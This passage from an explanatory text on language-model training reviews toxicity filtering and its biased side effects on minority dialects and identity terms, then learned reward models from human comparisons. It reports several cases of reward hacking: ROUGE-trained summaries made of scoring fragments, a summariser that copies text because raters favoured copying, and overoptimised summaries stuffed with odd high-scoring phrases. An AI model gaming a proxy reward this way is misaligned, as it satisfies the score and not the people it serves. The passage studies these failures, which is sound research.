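Their model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. To filter the training data, they scored every document with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the documents. Only 0.6 per cent of C4 scored 0.5 or higher, so more than 99 per cent of the documents it discarded scored below 0.5.

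For the output filter, the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first one with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the lowest-scoring one. The researchers trained a second classifier to produce these scores, so that Perspective would not be used both to filter the outputs and to evaluate them. They also tried steering the decoding with a method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activations at each token to lower the predicted toxicity while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

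The researchers ran each version on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

| Version | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Steered decoding | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

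The best earlier method, PPLM on a different model, had reached 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. The combination was a 17-fold improvement on that result and a more than 40-fold improvement on DeepMind's own untreated model.

People then judged 300 samples from each version. At least three raters read each sample and decided whether the continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt. High-scoring texts had become rare, so the researchers oversampled them and corrected for this when they calculated averages. The interventions also lowered the average human toxicity rating, and versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings.

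Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the interventions became stronger. After strong intervention, most of the texts that Perspective scored as probably toxic were false positives. The evidence is weak for the combination of all three methods, because only three of its samples scored above 0.75.

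Most of a classifier's flags can become false alarms when an intervention removes a larger share of the toxic texts than of the harmless ones the classifier misreads. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of a model's texts, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. If an intervention removes 95 per cent of those toxic texts but only half of the harmless ones, 4 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones remain. Most flags are then wrong, although the classifier has not changed.

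Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring outputs from a model with both filters. They include a beer review, a passage about salmon and an advertisement for double bass lessons, with scores of 0.90 or more. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness", "spiciest" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. Those letters probably caused Perspective's high scores. The output filter used a different classifier, which may not have made the same mistake, and that would explain why it did not remove these texts.

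Identity terms were another common source of false alarms. In the standard model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of all continuations and in 4.1 per cent of those that scored above 0.5. In the model with the strictest training-data filter, it appeared in 30.2 per cent of continuations that scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 random examples and judged 32 per cent to be false alarms, 34 per cent toxic and 34 per cent unclear. A developer who kept lowering the score would therefore also remove harmless mentions of gay people. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions in the score would make the text less toxic to human readers.

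### The cost for text about and by minority groups

The strictest training-data filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this with the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, the loss rose by 0.17, or 7 per cent. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent. Raters still found its writing about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant to the prompt as without the filter.

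The extra loss was larger for some groups than for others, which created biases that the standard model didn't have. On Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors, the standard model had almost identical losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. It also raised the loss more for African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for European Americans. The increase was largest for Hispanic Americans, even though the standard model had predicted sentences about them best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans.

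The standard model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English. Optimising against toxicity scores widened this gap by raising the loss more on the African-American English tweets. Perspective scored 27.9 per cent of these tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4 per cent of the white-aligned ones, so a filter based on its scores would remove more of the African-American English. Even before filtering, the model had little of the dialect to learn from, since it makes up about 0.07 per cent of the documents in C4.

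*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reported the same pattern in another model, GPT-2 medium. The researchers tested further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, and GeDi, which steers a large model with a smaller one trained on toxicity labels. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The loss rose by about 0.74 and 1.46 per token, respectively.

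To test the effect on dialect, Xu and colleagues used tweets that existed in both an African-American English and a white-aligned version, which largely rules out subject matter as the explanation for any gap. Without any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the African-American English versions. As the researchers strengthened GeDi, the ratio climbed to almost 400, at a setting so extreme that few developers would use it. The gap also grew with strength for every other method they measured this way.

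They also asked crowd workers to compare each treated model's continuations with those of plain GPT-2. In this test they included a fourth method, which generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic. Every method reduced toxicity but also made the model more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. The quality losses were larger than in DeepMind's study, which used different models, methods and questions. The questions may have contributed to the gap because workers who must pick the better of two texts can register small differences that disappear when they rate each text separately.

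Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels, which carry the biases against dialect and identity terms described earlier. The labels are a more plausible cause than any one algorithm, since methods as different as further training and steered decoding had the same side effect. The two groups used different models and test texts, but their results are not fully independent, because both relied on classifiers trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected or had people label.

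### How a small average loss can hide a biased filter

A filter can all but stop a model from writing about a group while hardly changing its loss on text about that group. Welbl and colleagues prove this for an output filter that accepts a text x with probability c(x) and otherwise makes the model try again. Let ε be the lowest acceptance probability for any text. If the original model writes x with probability p(x), the filtered model writes it with probability

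p′(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z,

where Z is the average acceptance probability. Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, so p′(x) ≥ ε p(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives the loss per token:

−ln p′(x) / n ≤ −ln p(x) / n − ln(ε) / n.

The filter can therefore raise the loss by at most −ln(ε)/n. Suppose a biased classifier marks every text about an actress as toxic, and the filter accepts only one such text in a hundred million. The model would then almost never write about actresses, but its loss on a 500-token article about one would rise by at most 0.037, since −ln(ε) is about 18.4. That is less than a quarter of the 0.17 that the training-data filter added on the least toxic documents.

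The loss is an average over tokens, but the filter makes one decision about the whole text, so that decision raises the average less when the text is longer. Welbl and colleagues estimated that picking the best of four outputs would raise the loss by no more than 0.13 for any gender or ethnic group they tested. They warn against taking such small, similar increases as evidence of fairness, because a small gap in loss between groups is only weak evidence that there is no bias, even though a large gap is a sign of it.

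The argument extends to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, which lies between 0 and 1, and training reaches the target distribution for a penalty coefficient β. By the same steps, the loss rises by at most 1/(βn), which is 0.02 for β = 0.1 and n = 500 tokens. Yet a harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores at 1 becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to one that it scores at 0. To find this kind of error, a developer has to examine what the model writes as well as how well it predicts existing text.

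### Toxicity scores during pretraining

Another drawback of filtering the training data is that the model learns less about toxic text. A toxicity detector built on the internal representations of DeepMind's filtered model was slightly less accurate than one built on the standard model. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to let a model learn from offensive text without learning to produce it. They used toxicity scores during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

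They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Detoxify, the open classifier from Unitary, scored the training text sentence by sentence because it had itself learned mostly from short comments. The reward for a sentence was minus its toxicity score. The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using this reward:

- Filtering removes documents with a low average reward and repeats the remaining ones until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
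- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence, depending on whether its reward passes a threshold. When people later use the model, the text begins with the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training treats acceptable sentences normally but lowers the probability of each token in a bad sentence.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by exp(R/β), where R is its reward. This is the same exponential weight as in the target distribution, applied to existing sentences instead of the model's own samples.
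- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the reward the model expected at each token.

Conditional training worked best overall. Across 4,096 samples generated without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, a 13-fold reduction. The two regression methods improved the score only slightly. Korbak and colleagues then had another language model write prompts designed to provoke offensive replies, using the most successful prompts from earlier rounds as examples. After ten rounds, conditional training still had a large advantage over ordinary pretraining, and unlikelihood training resisted the attack best. But every model's replies were still becoming more toxic, with no sign of levelling off.

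Conditional training did little harm to the model's general ability. The model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while unlikelihood training did very badly on this test. The conditional model used a somewhat narrower range of words, but its text was not noticeably more repetitive. The researchers also tried introducing the scores only in the last half or the last tenth of training. Toxicity was higher in both cases than when the scores were used throughout, which suggests that it is easier to prevent unwanted behaviour than to remove it later. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results with PaLM 2 by adding such markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

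Detoxify supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so part of the 13-fold reduction may come from avoiding harmless text that Detoxify wrongly scores as toxic. Conditional training may make such errors harder to notice. If the classifier marks harmless sentences about gay people as bad, the model still learns to predict them, and its loss on them can stay low. But it also learns that they don't follow the "good" marker, which users always include when they generate text.

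### Toxicity as a reward in reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a later training stage, but left out the results because they could not make it competitive with their other methods. One possible difficulty is that a single score for a whole response gives little information about which part was offensive. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared such a reward with one given after every sentence.

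Let T(y) be Perspective's score for a response y made up of sentences y₁ to y_L. The whole-response reward is

R(y) = 1 − T(y).

For the other version, the researchers scored the response again after each new sentence and rewarded the fall in toxicity:

r_j = T(y₁ … y_{j−1}) − T(y₁ … y_j).

When these rewards are added up, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the score before the first sentence, T₀, and the score of the full response remain:

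r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L = T₀ − T(y) = R(y) + (T₀ − 1).

T₀ doesn't depend on the response, so the total differs from the whole-response reward by a constant. The constant doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, and it cancels out of the target distribution because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor. As long as training counts early and late rewards equally, both versions of the reward have the same optimal model.

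Sentence rewards and a whole-response reward differ in how easily the model can learn from them. Suppose T₀ is 0 and the score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.50 after the third. The whole-response reward is −0.50, and it applies to all three sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.10. A token can't affect what came before it, so the training algorithm credits it only with rewards from its own sentence onwards. These sum to −0.50 for the first sentence, −0.45 for the second and +0.10 for the third. The harmless last sentence is no longer penalised for the insult before it. The first sentence still is, and only further samples in which the same opening has a less toxic continuation can correct this.

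Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on both rewards, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and responses of up to 48 tokens. They took the highest toxicity score among four responses to each prompt and averaged it over the test prompts. As a rough measure of fluency, they also used perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, where lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
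| GPT-2 without training on the reward | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts, another steering method | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The model with sentence rewards ended up less toxic and more fluent, and it improved in fewer training steps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the reward, because the two runs used different KL penalties. The researchers chose settings that gave similar fluency, β = 0.3 for the whole-response reward and β = 0.1 for the sentence rewards. With a reward between 0 and 1, the target distribution can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to exp(1/0.3), or 28, when β = 0.3, and up to exp(1/0.1), or 22,000, when β = 0.1. Part of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from the weaker penalty. Sentence rewards seem to have let the researchers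 relax the penalty without losing fluency.

Perspective provided the reward in both runs and also measured the outcome. If it gives a harmless mention of a minority a toxicity score of 0.8, the sentence-level reward will locate that mention more precisely and train the model to avoid it sooner.

### Checking the result with other classifiers

A simple precaution is to measure toxicity with a classifier that was not used in training. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three such classifiers alongside the reward model. The paper is mainly about how to choose which samples a model should learn from. In standard reinforcement learning, every sampled response contributes to the update. The paper's method drops a response if it estimates that learning from it would not move the model towards higher expected reward. The finest-grained version makes this decision separately for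 each layer of the network.

The researchers trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that is small by 2026 standards, to continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts in at most 30 tokens, with a hate-speech detector as the reward model. Layer-by-layer selection was about five times faster at reaching the reward that standard training reached after 80 steps. They then had the final models continue 500 other prompts and scored the results with the reward model, two English toxicity classifiers and a fourth classifier that earlier work had used as its main evaluator.

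Layer-by-layer selection cut toxicity to roughly a tenth of its level under standard training, as measured by all four classifiers. The average fell from 6.98 to 0.68 per cent on the fourth classifier and from 0.20 to 0.02 per cent on the reward model. But the fourth classifier's average for the standard model was 35 times the reward model's, so the check supports the comparison between training methods much better than any claim about how toxic the final model is.

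Outside classifiers can also expose gains that exist only in the reward. In a less successful variant, Hu and colleagues selected responses for the whole network at once, using the training loss instead of the expected reward. The reward model's average fell from 0.20 to 0.06 per cent, but the fourth classifier's average showed no improvement, going from 6.98 to 7.99 per cent with a standard error of 2.26.

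How much the three outside classifiers add depends on how far the errors of all four are independent. Write the score from classifier k as

s_k = t + b + e_k,

where t is the toxicity that people would perceive, b is an error that all the classifiers share, and e_k is an error peculiar to one of them. A model trained on s₁ can lower its score by reducing any of the three terms. If the other classifiers' scores fall as well, the gain can't consist only of e₁, which rules out tricks such as an odd spelling that fools one network. But a fall in t and a fall in b look the same to every classifier. If raters for all the training sets tended to mark African-American English as rude, a model that stopped using the dialect would improve on every score, and adding a fifth or a fiftieth classifier of the same kind would not reveal why.

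The two English classifiers in this test both learned from Jigsaw's toxic comments, so they are likely to share many errors. The fourth classifier has more independent labels. *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, alexandrainst's model card for a detector of this kind, describes a model that learned from Danish social media posts to identify offensive text in Danish. Hu and colleagues followed earlier work in applying their detector to continuations of English prompts. It probably doesn't share the specific biases of American raters, but it's unclear how well it recognises English insults.

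The evidence for measuring toxicity with a different classifier from the one used for filtering is mixed. Welbl and colleagues calculated how closely each classifier's ranking of texts matched human ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. After they filtered the training data with Perspective at a threshold of 0.05, Perspective's agreement fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while their own classifier's fell from 0.59 to 0.54. This is what one would expect if filtering makes the classifier used for it less reliable. But when they filtered outputs with their own classifier, its agreement rose slightly to 0.62 and Perspective's fell to 0.35.

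DeepMind researchers used human ratings to settle one such disagreement. When they repeated their test with tweets as prompts on the most strictly filtered model, at least one continuation had a Perspective score above 0.5 for 22 per cent of the African-American English prompts and 14 per cent of the white-aligned ones. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so their ratings again showed no sign of the gap in Perspective's scores.

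## Rewards learned from human comparisons: sentiment and summaries, 2019

Before developers fitted rewards to people's choices, they trained language models on rewards computed with a formula. For summaries, the formula was usually ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced these measures to evaluate summaries automatically, and developers later used them as a training target.

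### Word overlap as a reward

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Suppose the human-written summary, called the reference, is "The plane is stuck in China". The machine-written summary "Bad weather has grounded the aircraft" reports the same event, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference and scores 0.17 on ROUGE-1. "China is stuck in the plane" uses all six words and scores a perfect 1.0. The other two measures partly account for word order, but they also score the nonsensical summary higher, by 0.6 to 0 on ROUGE-2 and by 0.5 to 0.17 on ROUGE-L.

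Paulus, Xiong and Socher at Salesforce used ROUGE-L as a sequence-level reward in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). They used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a short list of highlights that served as the reference summary. They first trained a model to predict the references word by word, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the reward. Finally, they showed human readers 100 articles with the competing summaries, and five readers graded each summary for readability and relevance from 1 to 10.

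| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the references | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both at once | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward raised ROUGE scores, but readers found the summaries much worse. One summary, about a Formula 1 race, started with two good sentences and ended "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from the first model scored 41.6. Fragments like these probably add a few matching words with little penalty to the score. The following year, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the reward-only model out of its results table because of the model's poor readability.

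Paulus and colleagues repaired the damage by training on the reward and word prediction together. Word prediction kept the text fluent, much as the KL penalty does in later work.

ROUGE earned a good reputation because it ranks summarisation systems reliably when averaged over many documents. It is weak at scoring single summaries, which is what a reward has to do. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles and found a correlation between 0.26 and 0.30, depending on the version of ROUGE. About 60 per cent of the summaries with good ROUGE scores did not have good human ratings. Böhm and colleagues then fitted a reward to the ratings, and people rated summaries from systems trained on it higher than those from systems trained on ROUGE.

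### From four continuations to a reward model

Ziegler and colleagues were working on the same idea at OpenAI at the same time, with a larger language model (the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2) and a wider range of tasks. In the simplest task, the model read a 32- to 64-token passage from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. The goal was a "positive and happy" continuation in one experiment and a "vividly descriptive" one in another.

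Raters hired through the company Scale AI saw the passage with four continuations and chose the best. The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The researchers trained it on each of the raters' choices only once, so that it would not memorise them. They then trained the language model on this reward, with the KL penalty, using two million continuations.

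For these style tasks, they adjusted the penalty coefficient β during training to hold the KL divergence from the original model at about 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. (A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural.) Ten nats over 24 tokens means that the trained model typically made each token it wrote about 1.5 times as likely as the original model did, which multiplies to a factor of about 22,000 for the whole continuation.

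An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but apart from the raters' inconsistency, Ziegler and colleagues ran into three problems:

- Two good raters could use the scale differently. If one gives three texts 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 7, 8 and 9, they agree on the order, but someone has to convert one scale into the other before fitting a reward, and the conversion is noisy.
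- Ratings bunched around values such as 7 and 8. A worker who typed 7 every time without reading would then be close to the right answer most of the time, and could slip past the checks meant to catch careless workers.
- Ratings drifted as the model changed. Raters got used to better text, so a continuation that earned an 8 in the first week might earn a 6 later.

Having raters choose the best of four texts on the same screen avoids most of these problems. There is no scale to convert, a worker who always picks the first option is right only a quarter of the time, and a rater whose standards have risen can still pick the best one.

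### What the choices leave open

The price of dropping ratings is that nobody records how good the best option was. Take a fitted reward r(x, y) and add to it any function of the prompt alone:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The choice formula depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict exactly the same choices. Even unlimited comparisons can therefore determine r only up to a separate constant for each prompt, which is a much weaker constraint than determining it up to one constant for the whole function.

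This does not harm the training of a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows more generally that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal model under a KL penalty.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt would fit equally well if every score for that prompt shifted by a constant, which matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts. Suppose a summary of a news story scores 1.2 and a summary of a Reddit post scores 0.4. We can't conclude that the first is better, since adding 2 to every score for the Reddit post would fit the comparisons equally well. A rule such as "keep every response above 1" has the same defect. Ziegler and colleagues set the average score over all prompts to 0, but this removes only one constant shared by all prompts. Their training also included a score that did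 not come from comparisons, which was −1 for any continuation without a full stop in the right place, whatever the prompt. If the fitted scores for some prompt were around −2, the model would have scored higher there by leaving the full stop out.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how serious this is in practice, using six open reward models, three of which had learned from pairwise preferences. They pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, where each response had a human rating of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 per cent that each model scored highest. These averaged 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average that the reward model gave to other responses to the same prompt. This can't change the order of the responses to any one prompt, yet the average rating of the selection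 fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall was for a model trained on pairwise preferences.

So the constants carried useful information that the training objective did not require. This is probably because one network scores responses to every prompt, and signs of a good answer that it learns on one prompt raise its scores on others. Such transfer is helpful but not guaranteed. Ratings do supply the information missing from the training objective. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without each prompt's average rating. The models trained with it selected better responses across prompts, by 0.12 points at the larger of two model sizes, but were slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt.

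Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also fix the constants relative to one another, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds for collecting them. But it is odd to ask a person whether a summary of one article is better than a summary of a different article. Without such data, it seems right to follow the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), which advises reading scores as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

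### Five thousand choices for sentiment

The method worked well on the style tasks with little data. After training on 5,000 human choices, raters preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's for 88 per cent of passages on sentiment and 86 per cent on descriptiveness. Each comparison used 1,024 passages, with a majority vote of three raters on each. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference.

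Ziegler and colleagues also compared the model trained on human choices with one trained using a sentiment classifier. They trained the classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used its log-odds that a text is positive as the reward. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices in 77 per cent of contexts. The published samples suggest that the classifier, which was trained only on reviews, rewarded text that sounded like a satisfied customer. Continuing a tense scene from a fantasy story, the model trained with the classifier wrote "I love this. I love this whole room." The model trained on human choices wrote "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back."

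This is a fair result for learned rewards, although the raters came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training choices.

### A summariser that copies

Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues used the same CNN and Daily Mail articles as Paulus, along with Reddit posts that included the poster's own one-line summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). For each main model, the researchers gathered 60,000 human choices during training and refitted the reward model 19 times. This training did not use the reference summaries.

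The table gives the share of articles on which raters preferred its summary, again by a majority of three.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on the reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is. If each rater independently preferred the model's summary with probability 0.75, the majority would prefer it 84 per cent of the time. Even so, a 2019 model beating human writers by this margin needs an explanation, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves called the result worrisome. One clue is in the last row, where the model lost to a program that copies the opening of the article.

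After training, the model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles, but it was selective about what it copied. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 78 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". On Reddit it almost never copied an opening "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this can't be attributed to the reward model. The model scored worse on ROUGE than the one trained on the reference summaries.

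Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Raters were instructed to mark down summaries with information that was not in the text, but were not instructed to mark down copying. The original model sometimes copied, and was accurate when it did, so raters' choices reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from the model trained on these choices, and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For the model trained on the references, which paraphrased and often mixed up names, 8 and 19 were accurate. If this explanation is right, the problem was in the instructions the raters followed.

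But raters still preferred copied text to the references, which the researchers had read and thought were also mostly accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The second explanation is that raters used copying as a quick check, because seeing that a sentence occurs in an article takes much less time than deciding whether a paraphrase is faithful to it. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes so that training could go on, which made quality control difficult, and the researchers often discovered a decline in quality only after a run had finished.

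The second explanation may be unnecessary if the references were poor, and some were very poor. One Reddit author had summarized several paragraphs about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A rater could prefer three sentences copied from the post without taking any shortcut. The news highlights look better, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI project, found that its raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the highlights. The researchers were surprised, but after reading the raters' written explanations they concluded that the judgements were reasonable. The win over human writers is therefore weaker evidence of careless rating than it seemed in 2019.

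### How often the raters agreed

A later check by Ziegler and colleagues provides better evidence. Two authors answered 100 questions that five raters had already answered, and the team calculated how often two people chose the same one of the four options.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
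| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

Even the researchers who designed the tasks disagreed with each other on almost four in ten questions, though they were trying to be consistent. Much of this disagreement is due to the questions themselves. The four options came from one model and were often similar, and a rater may have to choose between a summary that leaves something out and one that gets a detail wrong.

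Disagreement shrinks the fitted scores. Suppose one option is the favourite, with probability p, and the other three share the rest equally. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/3.

For the raters' 38 per cent on sentiment, p is about 0.56, and the favourite's score exceeds the others' by the logarithm of 0.56/0.146, or about 1.35. For the authors' 62 per cent, p is about 0.78 and the gap is about 2.35. The raters' choices would therefore give gaps little more than half as large as the authors' choices would for the same texts. The smaller gaps are tolerable in themselves, because rescaling the scores to a variance of 1 stretches them again and, if the disagreement is random, more labels will average it out and put the texts in the right order.

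A bias that raters share does not average out. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula follows if every response has one true score, each rater adds a personal error to it, and the difference between a rater's errors on two responses follows a particular bell-shaped curve. If every rater adds a point for copied sentences, that point becomes part of what the formula treats as the true score rather than the personal error, and the reward model learns it. Copying then becomes a spurious feature of the reward, and collecting more labels would only make the estimate of its value more precise.

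The table gives a hint that something like this happened. On sentiment, raters agreed with the authors somewhat more often than with one another, as they would if they applied the authors' standard less carefully than the authors did. On summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than with the authors, which would happen if they shared a standard that the authors did not hold. This is only a hint because the figures for authors and raters have margins of error of five points either way, and the texts all came from the original model, which copied less than the trained one. But it points to the same conclusion as the authors' reading of the summaries.

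Scale's quality control could not have caught a shared habit of this kind. The company had a small group of trusted raters answer a set of questions, kept the questions on which several raters agreed, and mixed these in with the real ones to test freelance workers. It removed workers who often gave different answers. If the trusted raters favoured copied text, the test would have screened out workers who did not.

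Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in large batches between training runs, which leaves time to check them. They also proposed asking questions with less room for interpretation, such as what is wrong with a summary or how to correct it. Two people may disagree about which fault in a summary is worst but still agree that the faults they each found are real.

### The run with the signs reversed

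One training run went wrong for a reason that had nothing to do with raters. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The natural guess is that the model would then produce gibberish. It produced fluent text instead, and the reason lies in how the code combined the reward with the KL penalty. For each response, the training algorithm was meant to maximise

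R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)).

Reversing the sign of R alone turns this into

−r(x, y) + β log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)),

and the penalty for leaving natural language becomes a bonus. The bonus is enormous. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a random string of 24 tokens has a probability of roughly 1 in 50,257²⁴ under the original model. A model that always wrote that string would have a log-ratio of about 260. Even at a β of 0.03 this is worth 7.8, when the scores of ordinary text have a standard deviation of 1. The quickest way to a high total would be to write something no person would ever write, and the mood of the text would hardly count.

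The same bug, however, also reversed the sign of the penalty itself. The penalty had now changed sign twice and was a penalty again, so the model was maximising

−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)).

The target distribution for this objective is π0(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β)/Z, the original model reweighted towards the texts with the lowest rewards. These texts are still ordinary English because π0 is a factor in the formula.

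Raters on the sentiment task had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, however cheerful they were. With the sign of the reward flipped, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues remarked that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A reward model that has learned what people object to can be used to train a language model to produce such content just as well as to avoid it, depending on the sign of the reward.

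The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out after training had finished. They suggested letting raters halt training when they see something badly wrong, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull the Andon cord to stop production. The four-way choice gives raters no way to do this. A rater who sees four explicit continuations still has to pick one, and the data will record only that it was better than the other three.

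## Experiments on how far a learned reward can be optimised

Ziegler and colleagues held their style models at a fixed distance from the original model, so those runs did not show what happens when training optimises a learned reward further. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by training several summarisers against one reward model, each with a different strength of KL penalty, and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with people's choices.

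The most heavily optimised summaries were bizarre. Summaries of two Reddit posts, one about wanting to take up gymnastics and the other about a problem at work, both contained the words "stubbornly postponees" and a demand to change "this dumbass shitty ass policy". The model had apparently learned to use wording that scored well, whatever the post was about.

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human judgements, because people have to rate fresh samples at every stage of optimisation for every reward model studied. The most influential experiments on overoptimisation therefore did not use human raters.

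### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large reward model and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons and used 90,000 to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's output for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

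The experiments used both reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes the distribution of text that reaches the user without changing the model itself, and the KL divergence of that distribution from the base model has an exact formula.

To derive it, let u be the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n candidates could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore makes the response n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was before. KL is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning responses. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, so

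KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

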